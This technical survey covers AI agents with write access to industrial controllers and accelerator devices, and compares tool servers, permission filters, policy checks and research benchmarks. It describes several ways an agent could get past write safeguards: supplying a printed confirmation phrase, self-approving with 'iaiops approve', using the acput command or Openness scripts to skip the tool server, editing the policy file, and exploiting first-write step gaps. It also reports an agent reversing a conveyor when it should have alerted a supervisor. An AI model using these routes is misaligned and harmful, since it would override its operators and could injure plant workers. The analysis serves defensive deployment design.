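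Engineers use "download" for copying a program from the workstation to the PLC and "upload" for copying it from the PLC to the workstation. Someone used to the internet meanings of these words could misread a prompt to approve a download as a request to fetch a file.

TiaCommander is a tool server for TIA Portal, Siemens' engineering software. A4 Studio, a company of automation engineers and programmers, offers it free during a test period, and Siemens has no part in it. It covers the whole sequence, as the list of functions in Glama's *TiaCommander* shows:

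| Step | What happens | Does it change the running plant? | Tool and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The project gets new logic or values | No | `blocks_write`, `db` and others |
| Compile | TIA Portal checks the program and translates it for the PLC | No | `blocks_read`, `compile_all` |
| Compare | TIA Portal looks for differences between the project and the PLC | No | `diagnostics`, `compare_online_offline` |
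| Download | The PLC receives the new program | Yes | `download_upload`, `download_to_device` |
| Start | The PLC runs the program | Yes | Part of the download by default |

The last row comes from an option called `startAfterDownload`, which is true by default. If a technician has stopped the PLC to repair tank 3's stirrer, a download could restart the PLC unless the mode selector or some other lock prevents it. A second option, `stopModules`, is false by default. Judging by its name, the model would have to set it to true before a download could stop a running PLC.

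An edit can affect the plant long after the conversation ends. For example, the assistant could use the action `set_start_value` to change the start value of tank 3's setpoint from 75 to 60. The tank stays at 75. A week later, an engineer corrects a fault in the stirrer's logic and downloads the project. The default download mode, `software_changes`, appears to send every change in the PLC's software, including the assistant's edit. If the engineer chooses to reset the data blocks, where the program keeps its values, the setpoint changes to 60.

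So a plant can't treat an assistant as advisory just because it has no download function. Before downloading, the engineer needs to look at all the differences, which `compare_online_offline` lists object by object.

TiaCommander compiles the program before every download and blocks the download if compilation fails. Compiling finds faulty syntax and missing variables, but it doesn't show whether the heater will behave correctly. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how often programs compile but behave incorrectly. They gave seven language models 65 tasks that involved adding logic to an existing project, based on descriptions of ten industrial plants. They ran each finished program and compared its outputs with those of a hidden reference program.

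Their system scored an average of 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for the best of three earlier systems. In a separate trial with one model, the score rose from 23.1 to 54.1 as the team added checks, including tests on a running program. They also found that programs whose text met the requirements about equally well could behave very differently when run.

On 117 smaller tasks, 72.6% of the programs passed, but a program needed to satisfy only 80% of the required properties to pass. The team's engineers had found and corrected faults in the answer key for 43 of these tasks. The scores come from research tasks, and a program that differs from the reference isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, the scores are low enough that successful compilation is a poor reason to let a model download a program to a working tank's controller.

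An agent that tests its own code needs functions that would be dangerous on a live plant. Tu and colleagues' tool server can load a program, start and stop it, and force inputs (replace a sensor's reading with a chosen value). Forcing a reading of 20 degrees on tank 3's real controller would make it heat a tank that is already hot. The team's agent runs its tests on a separate copy of the program, and the system checks that no test addresses remain in the delivered version. Any edit invalidates all earlier test results.

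### One tool for checking and downloading

TiaCommander has 230 functions, called actions, packed into 19 tools. In most of the tools, an argument named `action` selects what the tool does. These calls both use `download_upload`:

```json
{
  "name": "download_upload",
  "arguments": {
    "action": "download_check",
    "deviceName": "PLC_Tank3"
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "name": "download_upload",
  "arguments": {
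    "action": "download_to_device",
    "deviceName": "PLC_Tank3",
    "confirm": "I understand this will modify the PLC"
  }
}
```

The first call checks whether a download would be possible, and the second carries it out. Both calls use the tool name `download_upload`, so a filter that compares only tool names has to allow both or block both. For the same reason, an engineer who chooses "always allow" for the check may also approve the download.

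A4 Studio requires a confirmation phrase for downloads and a few other actions, but prints the phrase in the action's description, so the model can supply it without asking anyone. The `configure_connection` action, which sets up the route for downloads, takes a confirmation and also has an option named `skipConfirm`.

Other tools combine harmless and riskier actions too:

| Tool | An action that reads | An action that changes something |
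|---|---|---|
| `db` | `get_structure` | `set_start_value` changes a start value in the project |
| `tag` | `search` | `delete_table` deletes a table of tags |
| `watch` | `get_entries` | `add_entry` can prepare a forced value |
| `diagnostics` | `get_plc_status` | `configure_connection` sets up a connection to a PLC |
| `session` | `get_project` | `save` makes edits to the project permanent |
| `live_data` | `read_db` | `set_credential` stores a PLC password |

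Blocking `download_upload` completely is still worthwhile. The assistant can then no longer run the check before a download or upload a program, but an advisory assistant can do without both. It can still compile with `blocks_read` and compare the project with the PLC through `diagnostics`. For the assistant to answer questions about tank 3's program and current values, the client needs to allow little more than `session`, `blocks_read`, `xref` (which finds where the program uses a variable) and `live_data`.

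A finer separation requires a filter that reads the arguments. TiaCommander communicates with the client through standard input and output, so a gateway that inspects HTTP headers can't help. The plant could put a small program between the two and have it apply a rule like this:

```python
ALLOWED = {
    "session": {"connect", "get_project", "list_devices"},
    "blocks_read": {"list", "get_interface", "compile_all"},
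    "diagnostics": {"get_plc_status", "compare_online_offline"},
    "download_upload": {"download_check"},
}

def permitted(call):
    action = call["arguments"].get("action")
    return action in ALLOWED.get(call["name"], set())
```

Unlike a filter on tool names, this rule also blocks new actions in tools that the plant already allows. TiaCommander grows mostly by adding actions. The directory page *TiaCommander* lists 16 tools and 166 actions in an old summary, and 19 tools and 230 actions in its current figures. One of the three new tools accounts for 15 of the 64 new actions. A filter on tool names would miss any that were added to existing tools.

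Packing keeps the tool list short. *T-IA Connect*, another server for TIA Portal, instead has more than 393 separate tools. mcpso.pages.dev's *T-IA Connect (Siemens TIA Portal)* lists downloading among the server's functions. A filter on tool names can separate reading from downloading if each has its own tool, but whoever installs the server has to sort through hundreds of names to set up the filter.

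A server's developer could also group actions by their effect. A4 Studio nearly does this with `blocks_read` and `blocks_write`, though `blocks_read` also compiles. Moving `download_to_device` into a separate tool would add only one tool to the list, and would let clients block downloads or ask the user before each one.

None of these filters covers other programs the assistant can use. A4 Studio strongly recommends using TiaCommander with Desktop Commander, which gives the model a command line and access to the computer's files. Other programs on that computer can also use Openness, TIA Portal's programming interface, so a model with a command line could write a script that downloads to the PLC without TiaCommander.

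Windows can restrict access to Openness. The setup instructions of *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, a smaller project, require the user to belong to a Windows group named "Siemens TIA Openness". Removing the assistant's Windows account from that group should block any script that uses Openness, but it would also stop the assistant from reading the project.

The controller can also refuse a download. An engineer can set a Siemens PLC to allow reading but require a password for changes. TiaCommander can store PLC passwords for reading live values, and whoever installs it should give it only a password that grants read access.

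If the assistant only helps with programming, the plant can run it on a computer that has no network connection to the PLC, where editing and compiling still work. An engineer then reviews the result and downloads it to the PLC from another workstation.

### Agents from the manufacturers

Siemens sells its own agent for TIA Portal, the Eigen Engineering Agent. Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) announced it in May as a tool that works inside the user's project, unlike a general chatbot into which an engineer pastes code. Siemens advertises the agent as able to act as well as advise.

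The actions Siemens describes take place in the project, where the agent writes control software, configures devices and designs operator screens. Two newer functions work earlier in the process. One reads a machine's electrical design, adds the machine's devices to the project and creates the matching tags. The other builds a complete project from a description in ordinary language. An engineer at the food factory could describe tank 3's heater, stirrer and valves and get a first version of the program that controls them.

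Siemens reports that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use the agent and that it works two to five times faster than people working by hand. Siemens doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured these figures.

The announcement doesn't say whether the agent can download to a controller. Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists automated tests among the agent's abilities. A buyer should ask whether those tests run on a simulated controller or a real one, since a test on a real one involves a download.

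KUKA, a robot manufacturer, uses the system from Tu and colleagues in iiQWorks, its software for PLC development. Development reportedly took 45% less time on average across several internal projects. The system's tool server can load and run programs, so operators of a plant with a similar system need to know which controllers its server can reach.

A plant should also ask Rockwell, Beckhoff, CODESYS and Schneider Electric whether their agents can download to a controller, whether the engineering software then requires a person to confirm, and whether an administrator can turn the function off. Even if an agent can't download, someone has to review its edits before the next engineer loads the project.

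## An accelerator control server that refuses writes not listed

Many tool servers let a model write unless the installer finds a way to stop it. PACSys, a Python library for the particle accelerators at Fermilab in Illinois, includes a tool server that refuses every write until someone lists the devices a model may change. The server can also limit the value written, the size of each change and the speed of change.

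Fermilab's control system is called ACNET. According to *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), ACNET is the main tool staff use to control the accelerator's thousands of devices, such as magnets and sensors. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) lists ACNET as the laboratory's legacy system. An ACNET device groups items, such as a reading, a setting and alarm limits, that OPC UA would usually present as separate nodes.

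It isn't clear who maintains PACSys. Its home page names no author or institution, and an account called fast-iota publishes the documentation. FAST is a Fermilab test facility, so the developer may well work there. The origin of *acsys-python*, a different Python client for ACNET, is clearer. Ecosyste.ms lists its publisher as fermi-ad, an organisation with a Fermilab web domain.

The project's pages don't name anyone who has used the tool server on an accelerator. The server is also fairly new. The description of PACSys 0.3.0 mentions it, but the description of 0.2.1 doesn't. However, *A High-Level Python Interface to the Fermilab ACNET Control System* reports that Fermilab staff used an older Python interface while commissioning FAST.

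### Three checks before a write

The server has three tools, which PACSys' *MCP Server* documents. `read_device` reads any device, `device_info` looks up a device's description and limits, and `write_device` changes a value. A write has to pass these checks in order, and the first refusal ends the process:

| Check | What the server compares | If the policy file has no entry for the device |
|---|---|---|
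| Device allowlist | The device's name with a list of names and patterns | Refuses the write |
| Value range | The new value with a minimum and a maximum | Lets the write pass |
| Step and rate | The new value with the last one the server wrote | Presumably lets the write pass |

Without a policy file, the PACSys allowlist is empty and the server refuses every write, so an installer has to name a device before a model can change it. PACSys calls this "Read-only by default". MCP PLC Core uses the same phrase for a server whose write tool works immediately.

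If an installer enters a range or step limit for a magnet but leaves the magnet off the allowlist, the model still can't change it. Putting a device on the allowlist without a range is more dangerous, because the server then accepts any number that passes the step check. Patterns make this mistake easier, because an entry like `M:*` allows every device whose name begins with "M:", including any that Fermilab adds later.

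### Testing the sample limits

The sample policy file allows writes to two devices:

| Device | Range | Largest step | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Z:ACLTST` | 0 to 100 | 5 | No limit |
| `Z:CUBE_Z` | No limit | 10 | 2 units per second |

For `Z:ACLTST`, four requests give these results:

| Last value the server wrote | New value | Range check | Step check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | Passes | 4, passes | The server sends the write to ACNET |
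| 40 | 47 | Passes | 7, fails | Refused |
| 98 | 102 | Fails | Not reached | Refused |
| None | 95 | Passes | Nothing to compare | The server sends the write to ACNET |

PACSys' *Supervised Mode*, which describes the policies, states that the step check always allows the first write to a device. The last row follows from this rule. If `Z:ACLTST` is at 40 and the server hasn't written to it yet, a model can move it to 95 in one call. The documentation doesn't mention a file that stores the last values written, so restarting the server probably clears them. A client such as Claude Code starts its own copy of the server, so the model could make one such jump in every new session.

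The server measures each step from its own last write, even if the device's setting has changed since then. Suppose the server wrote 40 and an operator later raised the setting to 90 from the control room. The server would allow a write of 44, which lowers the setting by 46, but refuse a write of 88, which lowers it by only 2.

Failed writes cause a similar error, because the server records a value when the policy allows it, even if ACNET then rejects the write. For example, if the device is at 40 and the model requests 44, 48, 52 and 56 while ACNET is rejecting writes, all four requests fail, but the server records 56 as the last value. Once ACNET accepts writes again, the server allows a request for 60, and the device jumps by 20. Reading the device's current setting before each step check would prevent all these errors, but would require an extra request each time.

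Even when the recorded value is correct, a step limit without a rate limit doesn't slow the model much. The model can raise `Z:ACLTST` from 40 to 100, the top of the allowed range, in twelve writes that each add 5 units, as fast as it can make the calls.

### A device without a range

`Z:CUBE_Z` has no range to stop it. PACSys' *API Reference* defines the rate in units per second, and the server stores the time of each write along with its value. A change has to satisfy both of these conditions:

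```text
|new value - last value| <= 10
|new value - last value| / seconds since last write <= 2
```

A change of 10 therefore needs a gap of at least 5 seconds. Starting from 0, a model that always takes the largest permitted step reaches these values:

| Time | Writes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 10 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 120 |
| 10 minutes | 120 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 7,200 |

If the server hasn't written to `Z:CUBE_Z` before, the model doesn't need the hour. The policy would allow 7,200 immediately, because the first write has no earlier value to compare with.

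According to the reference, whoever sets up a range check has to supply the limits. The reference lists no default range. ACNET's device database holds a minimum and maximum for a device's setting, and `device_info` returns them to the model. Nothing in the documentation suggests that the range check uses them, so an installer has to copy them into the policy file. ACNET or the equipment may also apply its own limits.

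The names suggest that at least `Z:ACLTST` is a test device, and a sample file can be incomplete without harming anyone. But installers copy sample files, and this one makes a device with two limits look well protected. One more line under the value ranges fixes it, here with an invented maximum of 50:

```toml
"Z:CUBE_Z" = [0.0, 50.0]
```

The range check also ignores values that aren't numbers, although `write_device` accepts text and lists too. If a model sends the text "200" for `Z:ACLTST`, the value may pass the range check and then be converted to a number before it reaches the device. An installer can check for this by sending "200" to a test device, first as text and then as a list with one item.

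The allowlist matches device names, not properties, so listing a magnet to let a model adjust its current might also let the model switch the magnet off or change its alarm limits. A similar test would show which writes the allowlist permits.

### Kerberos and the command line

Writes to ACNET also need Kerberos, a login system that gives a user a temporary ticket. If the policy file lists writable devices and there is no ticket, the tool server won't start. The user needs a suitable role or console class in ACNET too, so the control system can refuse a write that the policy file allows, as an OPC UA server can when a session lacks permission.

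In the default setup, each user's client starts a copy of the server that uses that user's ticket, so an analyst without a suitable role can't use an engineer's permissions. The server can also run as a network service, but the documentation describes no login for callers in that mode. Everyone who can reach the service might therefore be using the ticket of the person who started it.

The ticket weakens the policies in another way. PACSys reads it from a store on the user's computer, and the library includes a command for writing to a device:

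```text
acput -a kerberos Z:ACLTST 100
```

This command doesn't go through the tool server, so the allowlist and the range and step limits don't apply. The documentation's main example of a client is Claude Code, which can run commands. If the user approves the command, perhaps through an earlier "always allow", only ACNET can refuse the write. The agent may also be able to edit the policy file, which the examples keep in a project folder.

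To prevent this, the laboratory could keep the ticket on another computer. PACSys includes a separate program, `SupervisedServer`, which stands between other programs and ACNET and applies the same kinds of policy to all of them. If the ticket and the policy file were on that program's computer, an agent on the user's computer couldn't use the ticket or edit the policy file. Whoever installs the program would have to set a token for writing, because there is none by default and the program accepts connections on every network interface. The Claude Code setup would also need some adapting, because it connects to ACNET by a different protocol.

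### A dry run, an approval and a saved value

Industrial-AIOps, an open-source package for finding out why a production line stopped, protects writes by other means. It reads 15 industrial protocols, and ten of its 206 tools write to devices. None of the ten uses OPC UA or Modbus, so the package can't change equipment it reaches through those protocols.

It can write to Siemens controllers. Suppose a model uses `s7_write_db` to lower tank 3's setpoint. By default the tool makes a dry run, which reads the current value and sends no change. Shortened and adapted to the tank, the reply looks like this:

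```json
{ "dry_run": true, "before": 75.0, "would_write": 60.0 }
```

To make the change, someone has to issue a one-time approval, and the model has to repeat the call with `dry_run` set to false. The package then saves the old value, writes the new one and records how to reverse the change. PACSys' write tool returns only a success status and the device's address, not the old value.

| | PACSys | Industrial-AIOps |
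|---|---|---|
| Before anyone configures writing | Refuses every write | Makes a dry run |
| Devices that a model can change | Those on the allowlist | Any connected device of a type it can write to, except certain safety equipment |
| Limits on the value | Range, step and rate, if an installer enters them | None described |
| Approval | The client's prompt | A one-time approval in the package |
| Previous value | Missing from the reply | Saved, where the device allows it |

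The package describes its writes as "off by default", but its write tools remain in the list. One setting for isolated sites hides `mqtt_publish`, because that tool sends data off the computer, but leaves the other nine. The developer deliberately provides no switch that hides them all, saying that the caller should decide whether to allow a write. A setpoint of 600 would therefore go through if the approver missed the extra zero.

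An engineer can mark a controller as part of a safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous. Every write tool in the package then refuses to change that controller, even with approval. The tool for building controls, `bas_command`, also refuses commands to equipment for fire, smoke, emergency exits and pressurization.

The command `iaiops approve` grants the approval, so a plant should check whether a model with command-line access can run it and approve its own write.

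The developer tested all ten tools to confirm that a write without approval never reaches the part of the program that contacts the device. The tests exposed two faults, both since corrected. The log had recorded failed calls as successful, and a guard meant to stop repeated calls after 10 had let the same write be attempted 500 times, though each attempt was refused.

These were software tests. The developer publishes a table of the evidence for each protocol and gives the number verified on a physical device as "zero, for every protocol". For the Siemens protocol, the package exchanged real network messages, but with a server the developer had written from the specification. For EtherCAT, which connects drives and other fast machinery, the tests used only a stand-in for the network, although one of the EtherCAT tools can start or stop a machine. The saved value and the undo may therefore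 behave differently on a real PLC. Projects that publish no such table haven't necessarily tested more.

### Values that are allowed but wrong

A range check compares a number with two fixed limits. Suppose the limits for tank 3's setpoint are 55 and 80 degrees, and the tank now holds a product that spoils above 65. A write of 75 would pass the check even though it would spoil the product. The engineer can't lower the maximum to 65 because the usual product needs 75, and the range has to cover everything the tank ever holds. Industrial-AIOps has the same problem in its monitoring. It learns one normal range for each measurement, but according to its roadmap, the real range changes with the shift, the product and start-up.

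Limits on single values also miss bad combinations, such as tank 3's gentler temperature with the shorter holding time of the usual recipe.

A step limit can also block the right action. If `Z:ACLTST` were at 90 and had to go to 0 at once, the server would require 18 writes. Staff need another way to make urgent changes. At Fermilab, they would use the ordinary control screens.

Industrial-AIOps leaves this judgement to the approver. The dry run shows a change from 75 to 60, which helps only if the approver knows what is in the tank. Restoring the saved value of 75 an hour later may likewise be wrong if the product has changed.

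A program can check some conditions. PACSys lets developers write their own policies, and its documentation includes one that refuses requests outside business hours. A similar policy for tank 3 could refuse to change the heater's setpoint while the tank is nearly empty:

```python
class LevelPolicy(Policy):
    def check(self, ctx):
        if changes_heater(ctx) and read_level() < 50:
            return PolicyDecision(allowed=False, reason="Level too low")
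        return PolicyDecision(allowed=True)
```

The developer has to write `changes_heater` and `read_level`, because PACSys gives a policy the details of the request but not the state of the plant. The tool server's documented policy file has no entry for custom policies, so adding one means changing the server's code or using `SupervisedServer`. The check also depends on a working level sensor, and it covers only the danger the engineer thought of.

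## Experiments in which agents run machines through OPC UA methods

A plant depends more on checks like those in PACSys when a model often calls the wrong function. Several research groups have measured how often this happens with agents, which are language models that keep calling tools until they finish a task. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), Köhle, Anicic and colleagues from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich let agents run a simulated factory. Hofmann's group and a researcher in Stuttgart connected their agents to physical equipment.

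### A simulated factory of wooden blocks

The simulation copies a small physical demonstration line that puts up to five wooden blocks on a plate. A hexagonal conveyor links six modules: a plate dispenser, two assembly modules, an inspection station, a recycling station and a delivery station. Each module has its own OPC UA server, which offers its skills as methods, and an MCP server, which turns those methods into tools.

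To fill a simple order, an agent calls `PlacePlate` to put an empty plate on the conveyor and `MovePlate` to move it one step at a time. `LoadUnload` takes the plate into an assembly module, where `Insert` adds one block per call. The plate then moves to inspection and delivery. The order takes at least 18 calls.

Köhle and colleagues divided this work in three ways. In the monolithic arrangement, one agent has the tools of every module. In the orchestrator arrangement, a central agent runs the conveyor and gives tasks to six agents with one module each. The peer-to-peer arrangement has no central agent, so the six agents send each other messages, and each one controls the conveyor at its own edge. All the agents used Gemma4:31B, an open-weight model that ran on a local workstation. The team ran each of nine challenges ten times per arrangement, with these solve rates:

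| Challenge | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Monolithic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: Single orders, some with a refill or a recycled plate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6: Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: One assembly module holds only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 8: An assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 9: The conveyor reports success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |
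| Mean of all nine | 87% | 93% | 93% |

Nobody had programmed a response to the faults in challenges 7 to 9. In the conveyor challenge, one segment no longer moved plates clockwise, although `MovePlate` still returned success. The orchestrator sent the plate the other way in all ten runs. Köhle and colleagues attribute this to its view of the whole conveyor and its narrower range of tasks. The monolithic agent also had to manage assembly and inspection, and it often got stuck repeating failed moves. The peer-to-peer agents had to pass information about a blocked belt from one to another.

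Eight of the orchestrator's twelve failures came from the defective blocks. The central agent kept sending work back and forth between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly module. The two runs that succeeded took 258 and 292 calls, while an agent that already knew about the defective blocks would have needed only 18. In a simulation, such a loop wastes only computing time, but on a real line it would also wear out the machines and use up material.

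*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) describes a more general form of the conveyor problem, called operational ambiguity. It occurs when two histories, h and h′, look the same through a tool but have no safe next action in common:

```text
observation(h) = observation(h′)
safe_actions(h) ∩ safe_actions(h′) = ∅
```

If the call to start tank 3's cleaning sequence times out and the tool server can't read the sequence's state, even a better model can't tell from the timeout alone whether cleaning started. The agent should repeat the call if cleaning never started, but if it did, a repeat might run the sequence twice. Giving the agent access to a node that shows whether cleaning is running would resolve this.

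Köhle and colleagues gave their agents such information before every decision, in a summary of where each plate was, what the modules contained and how inspections had gone. When the team removed the summary from the monolithic arrangement, its solve rate fell from 93% to 88%, a difference of about five runs in 90, which could be chance. On the conveyor fault, solved runs fell from four to two. A real factory would need sensors to produce the same summary, and the experiment didn't include sensor noise or realistic network delays.

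### Possible operations and permitted ones

The tools available to an agent also depend on the state of the factory. A program called the tool availability manager works out which operations are physically possible and sends each agent a list. The agent's software then removes all other tools before it calls the model. The inspection tool, for example, appears only after a plate has entered the inspection module.

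Like other client-side filters, this one doesn't restrict other programs that can reach the server. The controllers would reject the impossible operations anyway, so the filter mainly prevents some failed calls. The team didn't run the agents without it, so the number of calls it prevents is unknown.

An operation can be possible even when the agent should not perform it. In a screenshot of the simulated factory, the manager allows three operations: loading a plate into the recycling module, moving the plate, and putting another plate on the conveyor. Another plate would fit, but adding one would be a mistake if no order needed it. At the food factory, a similar program would offer the cleaning sequence whenever tank 3's pumps and valves were ready, even if the assistant's job was only to explain temperatures.

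A tool list can instead depend on the user's authority. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a control platform for synchrotron beamlines, which supply researchers with intense X-rays. A session with a staff login gives the agent tools for setting devices. For high-stakes actions, the operator also has to answer a yes/no question in the chat. A plant could show a tool only when the operation is possible and the login allows it, with OPC UA method permissions as a backstop.

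Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a way to test whether agents respect their authority. Their framework defines three levels:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Explain, recommend checks and suggest that a person take over |
| Supervised | Propose limited corrections for a person to approve |
| Constrained autonomous | Propose actions within a fixed operating range |

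Under the framework from Misra and colleagues, an agent's authority can shrink during a fault but never grows at the model's request. The framework checks each proposed action for valid evidence, an understanding of the hazard, permission and acceptable physical consequences. An action that fails any of these checks gets no score, so a correct diagnosis can't make up for a forbidden action. In one distillation column case, the agent must refer the decision to a person. The group has not yet published results for any model.

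### A coating machine and a laboratory plant

Hofmann and colleagues gave five models the same 50 commands to carry out on a physical Siemens PLC. The models made 15 errors in 250 attempts, or 6%. GPT-5 Chat wrote the commands, and the team reviewed them. Thirty commands changed one or two parameters, and the other 20 changed three or four.

The scoring rewarded obedience, so a model would have lost the point for asking whether the user really meant a command. One command set the temperature to 0, and another lowered it by 100 and halved the speed. The team mentions human approval as a possible addition but describes no approval step or limit on values in its own system.

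The error rate also doesn't apply to the spray-coating machine, where the team used a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Users spoke their commands, so speech recognition could add errors. The machine coated a wire, cleaned its nozzle, and coated the wire again at a higher speed and over a greater length, but the team gives no accuracy figure for this machine. The model can read nodes that hold each process parameter's minimum and maximum, but the team doesn't describe a check that enforces these limits.

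*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Stuttgart, also used physical equipment. It combines five papers on agents and digital twins, which are software models that mirror a plant's state and offer its functions to other programs. In one experiment, agents using text-davinci-003, a model older than GPT-4, turned 50 tasks in ordinary language into plans for a modular production line in a laboratory. The line carried out 88% of the plans successfully.

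A later version reacts to events while the line is running. One program translates signals from the PLC into short messages, for example that a workpiece is at a certain holder. An agent responds with a function call and a reason for it, and another program passes the call to OPC UA or to ROS, the robotics software.

Xia compared the agents' calls with reference answers in 100 cases. Judging by the percentages, 68 were routine and 32 were exceptions, such as a missing part or a failed sensor. These are the shares of correct calls:

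| Model | Routine cases | Exceptions | Exceptions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 97% |
| Qwen2-7B | 63% | 69% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 3% | 91% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 9% |

In one of the exceptions, a conveyor failed to move forward. The correct response was to alert the supervisor, but the agent ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. The call was valid and the guess was reasonable, but reversing a jammed conveyor could injure someone who has reached in to clear the jam. The people who rated the agents' reasons gave this one 3 out of 5.

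GPT-4o's reasons in the exceptions averaged 4.0 out of 5 points, even though 19 of its 32 calls were wrong. The reasons for the wrong calls must have averaged at least about 3.3, even if those for the 13 correct calls all received 5. An operator who relies on the model's explanation when approving calls could easily approve many wrong ones.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on examples, in this case from operating the same system, brought it to 100%. Xia warns that such training changes how a model responds to every input, so it suits only plants whose situations are well known. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably handle more of the exceptions without extra training.

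Xia's agents could call only the functions the digital twin provided. The dissertation describes no separate rule about which of those functions an agent may use in a given situation. People monitored the experiments throughout.

In *Narrow and Deep* (2026), an agent on a full-size air-handling plant has tighter limits. Every setpoint change goes through one program, which checks an allowlist, the permitted range, and whether a person has written to the plant recently. The program also limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, enforces a wait between changes, and reads each value back after writing it. The check for recent human changes would have caught the operator change that the PACSys server missed.

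### Requests that an agent should question

These experiments show that agents can usually call well-described functions correctly when the request is one they should carry out. People in a plant also make mistaken or dangerous requests. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, wrote 209 commands for four control systems, many of them hazardous. They gave some of these to Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to turn into control actions. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to refuse unsafe requests:

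| Kind of command | Commands | Actions proposed without the instruction | Actions proposed with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a value outside the permitted range | 35 | 30 | 7 |
| Asks to bypass a protection | 87 | 83 | 66 |
| Claims that someone has approved it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless under normal conditions | 49 | 48 | 49 |

The instruction stopped most of the out-of-range values but few of the requests to bypass a protection. It had no effect on the claims of approval, but ten commands are too few to measure a rate reliably. A current model would probably refuse more.

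Even a perfect model can't judge some commands from the text alone. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a light curtain, a sensor that detects someone reaching into the machine, is clear, but dangerous when something blocks the beam. A model that sees only the text can't distinguish the two situations, so it gets one of them wrong if it always gives the same answer. Guessing doesn't improve the average. If the model allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when it isn't, so the expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2.

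Taukoor and colleagues built 15 such pairs and asked four models to allow or deny each command. A pair counted only if both answers were correct. Given the text alone, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B denied everything, so neither got any pairs right. Adding the safety rules without the machine's state didn't help them. With both the rules and the state, Mistral Small 24B solved 13 pairs, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 11 and Mistral 7B solved 4. Llama 3.1 8B solved none because it still denied almost everything.

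An ordinary program that applied the rules solved all 15 pairs. Its success was guaranteed because the same rules had determined the correct answers, but it shows that the task doesn't need a language model once someone has written the rules down. The tank-level policy in the PACSys example is also a rule-based check of this kind. None of the commands in the test ran on real or simulated equipment, and the state values were always complete and up to date.

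Researchers have studied ambiguous requests less. The models in Taukoor and colleagues' experiment could only answer "allow" or "deny", so they couldn't ask what a command meant. A fairer test would include commands such as "turn it down a bit" in a room with several tanks, and count a clarifying question as the right response.

The experiments on the simulated factory, the coating machine and the laboratory line also didn't test how agents respond to misleading text from the plant, such as a command planted in an alarm message. *NRT-Bench* (2026) provides a simulated control room for such tests, where an attacker sends messages to a team of agents running a plant.

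These experiments also do not measure how often an agent with write tools obeys an instruction only to advise, because their agents were assigned to operate the equipment. Xia's conveyor case comes closest, since the agent could have alerted the supervisor but moved the machine instead. *PVDetector* (2026), which is about detecting planted commands, includes a system prompt that limits a factory agent called LineMonitor to "read-only operational intelligence" from SCADA and production databases.

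A direct test could use a simulated tank 3. The assistant would have its advisory instruction, its reading tool, `write_opcua_node` and a login with write access. Researchers would ask it many times why the tank is warm and count how often it changes the setpoint. They could repeat the test with an impatient operator who says the food is about to spoil, and with a maintenance note that contains a planted command.

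## How an advisory deployment gains write capability

The assistant in that proposed test is told only to advise, but it has a write tool and a login that can write. A plant can end up with the same combination through ordinary installation and maintenance work. How easily this happens depends on what a tool server can do when first started and what a single change adds.

The table compares eleven of the servers. In the third column, "tool" means the server can leave a tool out, "argument" means a program checks the contents of each call, and "session" means the control system limits the login.

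| Server | When first started | Where something can restrict writing | What one setting or choice unlocks | When someone adds a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kukapay, OPC UA | Two write tools | None in the program | Nothing is left to unlock | The model gets it |
| mwieczorkiewicz, OPC UA | One write tool | Tool, session | `MCP_ALLOWED_TOOLS` can bring `opcua_write` back in read-only mode | Read-only mode hides it until the developer classifies it |
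| OPC Foundation, OPC UA | Nine tools that make changes | Tool, session | Leaving out `--profile` gives the model everything | A wildcard in the version number brings it in |
| ETM, WinCC OA | Read-only in the newest sample, if the last line counts | Tool | `dp_set` allows changes to datapoint values | A new entry stays out, but a new tool in an allowed entry may come in |
| Inductive Automation, Ignition | No tools | Tool, and argument if the script has a check | `"*"` exposes every tool in a project | `"*"` exposes it, a list of names doesn't |
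| Nodeblue, Ignition | Write tools disabled | Tool, plus the endpoints on the gateway | `--enable-writes` allows tag writes and any Python script | A live tool needs a matching endpoint |
| indyiq-pi-mcp, PI | Eight tools that only read, according to the maker | Tool, session | An account with write permission lets other programs write with the same password | A write tool would work if the account can write |
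| logix-mcp, Rockwell controllers | Two write tools | None in the program | Nothing is left to unlock | The model gets it |
| ThinkPLC-MCP, Siemens controllers | Several write tools | Session | A login through `Api-Login` gives every user that account's permissions | The controller checks the account's permission |
| TiaCommander, TIA Portal | Can load programs into a PLC | Argument, but the model can supply the confirmation | "Always allow" for the check may cover the download | New actions arrive inside tools that the client already allows |
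| PACSys, ACNET | Refuses every write | Argument, session | `M:*` allows every device whose name starts that way | A new device that matches the pattern becomes writable |

Six of the eleven servers offer write tools as soon as they start. The eleven aren't a representative sample, so the proportion in working plants could be quite different.

The plant has no separate login to restrict with ETM's server or logix-mcp. An OPC UA server can refuse kukapay's anonymous session, but only if someone has configured it to.

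### Routes that nobody has to choose

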